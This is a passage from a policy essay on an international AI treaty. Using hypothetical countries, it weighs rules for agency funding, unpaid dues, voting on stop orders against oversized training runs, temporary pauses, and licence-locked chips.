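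The treaty has to settle in advance what happens to the chips if the agency runs short of money. Under the MIRI draft, operators must power off their hardware if the technical body decides that monitoring can't provide enough assurance. If a lack of inspectors counted as grounds for that decision, Arden could shut down data centres in Belmar by not paying its dues. But if inspections lapsed instead, Arden could use the same tactic to escape them. The treaty should therefore forbid shutdowns caused only by a lack of money and require the agency, as long as it inspects anyone, to keep inspecting countries that haven't paid.

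Arden should lose its say over the agency's budget and appointments until it pays. It should probably keep its vote on stop orders, because a country with no say in those orders would have little reason to obey them and might leave. The agency could also charge a levy on chip sales instead of relying on governments for money. If the members' companies bought $200 billion of AI chips a year, a 0.1% levy would cover the whole budget, though Arden could still pass a law forbidding its companies to pay.

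#### The vote is deadlocked

Suppose the agency finds that a developer in Belmar is training a model far above the agreed limit. Arden, Castria and Estow vote to stop the run, while Belmar and Delmark vote against. The order falls one vote short, so the run continues.

The opposite default would be to stop the run unless four countries voted to let it continue. Any two countries could then halt any developer, even if their only reason was that it was ahead of their own. Neither default is neutral, because each lets two countries get their way by blocking a vote.

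A short pause would be a reasonable compromise. Once the agency had reported a serious violation, three votes could pause the run for 14 days, but only once for each finding. At $2 million a day, the figure used in the previous section, the pause would cost $28 million. Belmar's developer could use the time to shrink the run, and the agency could check that it had. Similarly, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to the draft's limits alone, but those changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

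If the vote is still three to two after 14 days, the run resumes. The three countries that wanted to stop it can refuse to sell Belmar more chips, or shut down any part of the run that uses data centres on their territory. But they may still fail to stop a dangerous run. That's a serious drawback of requiring four votes, and the countries would have to weigh it against the risk of rivals shutting down harmless runs.

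Chips with expiring licences would disrupt this arrangement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that, when governments can't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones so that the chips don't all lock. But if the five countries renewed each country's licences separately, by majority vote, Arden, Castria and Estow could shut down Belmar's chips by refusing to renew its licences. That would take only three votes, although the treaty requires four for a stop order. Aarne and Petrie also describe a fallback in which small jobs would always remain possible, but a large training run would still be stopped. The five countries would do better to buy chips that only measure, and leave every stop order to an open vote.
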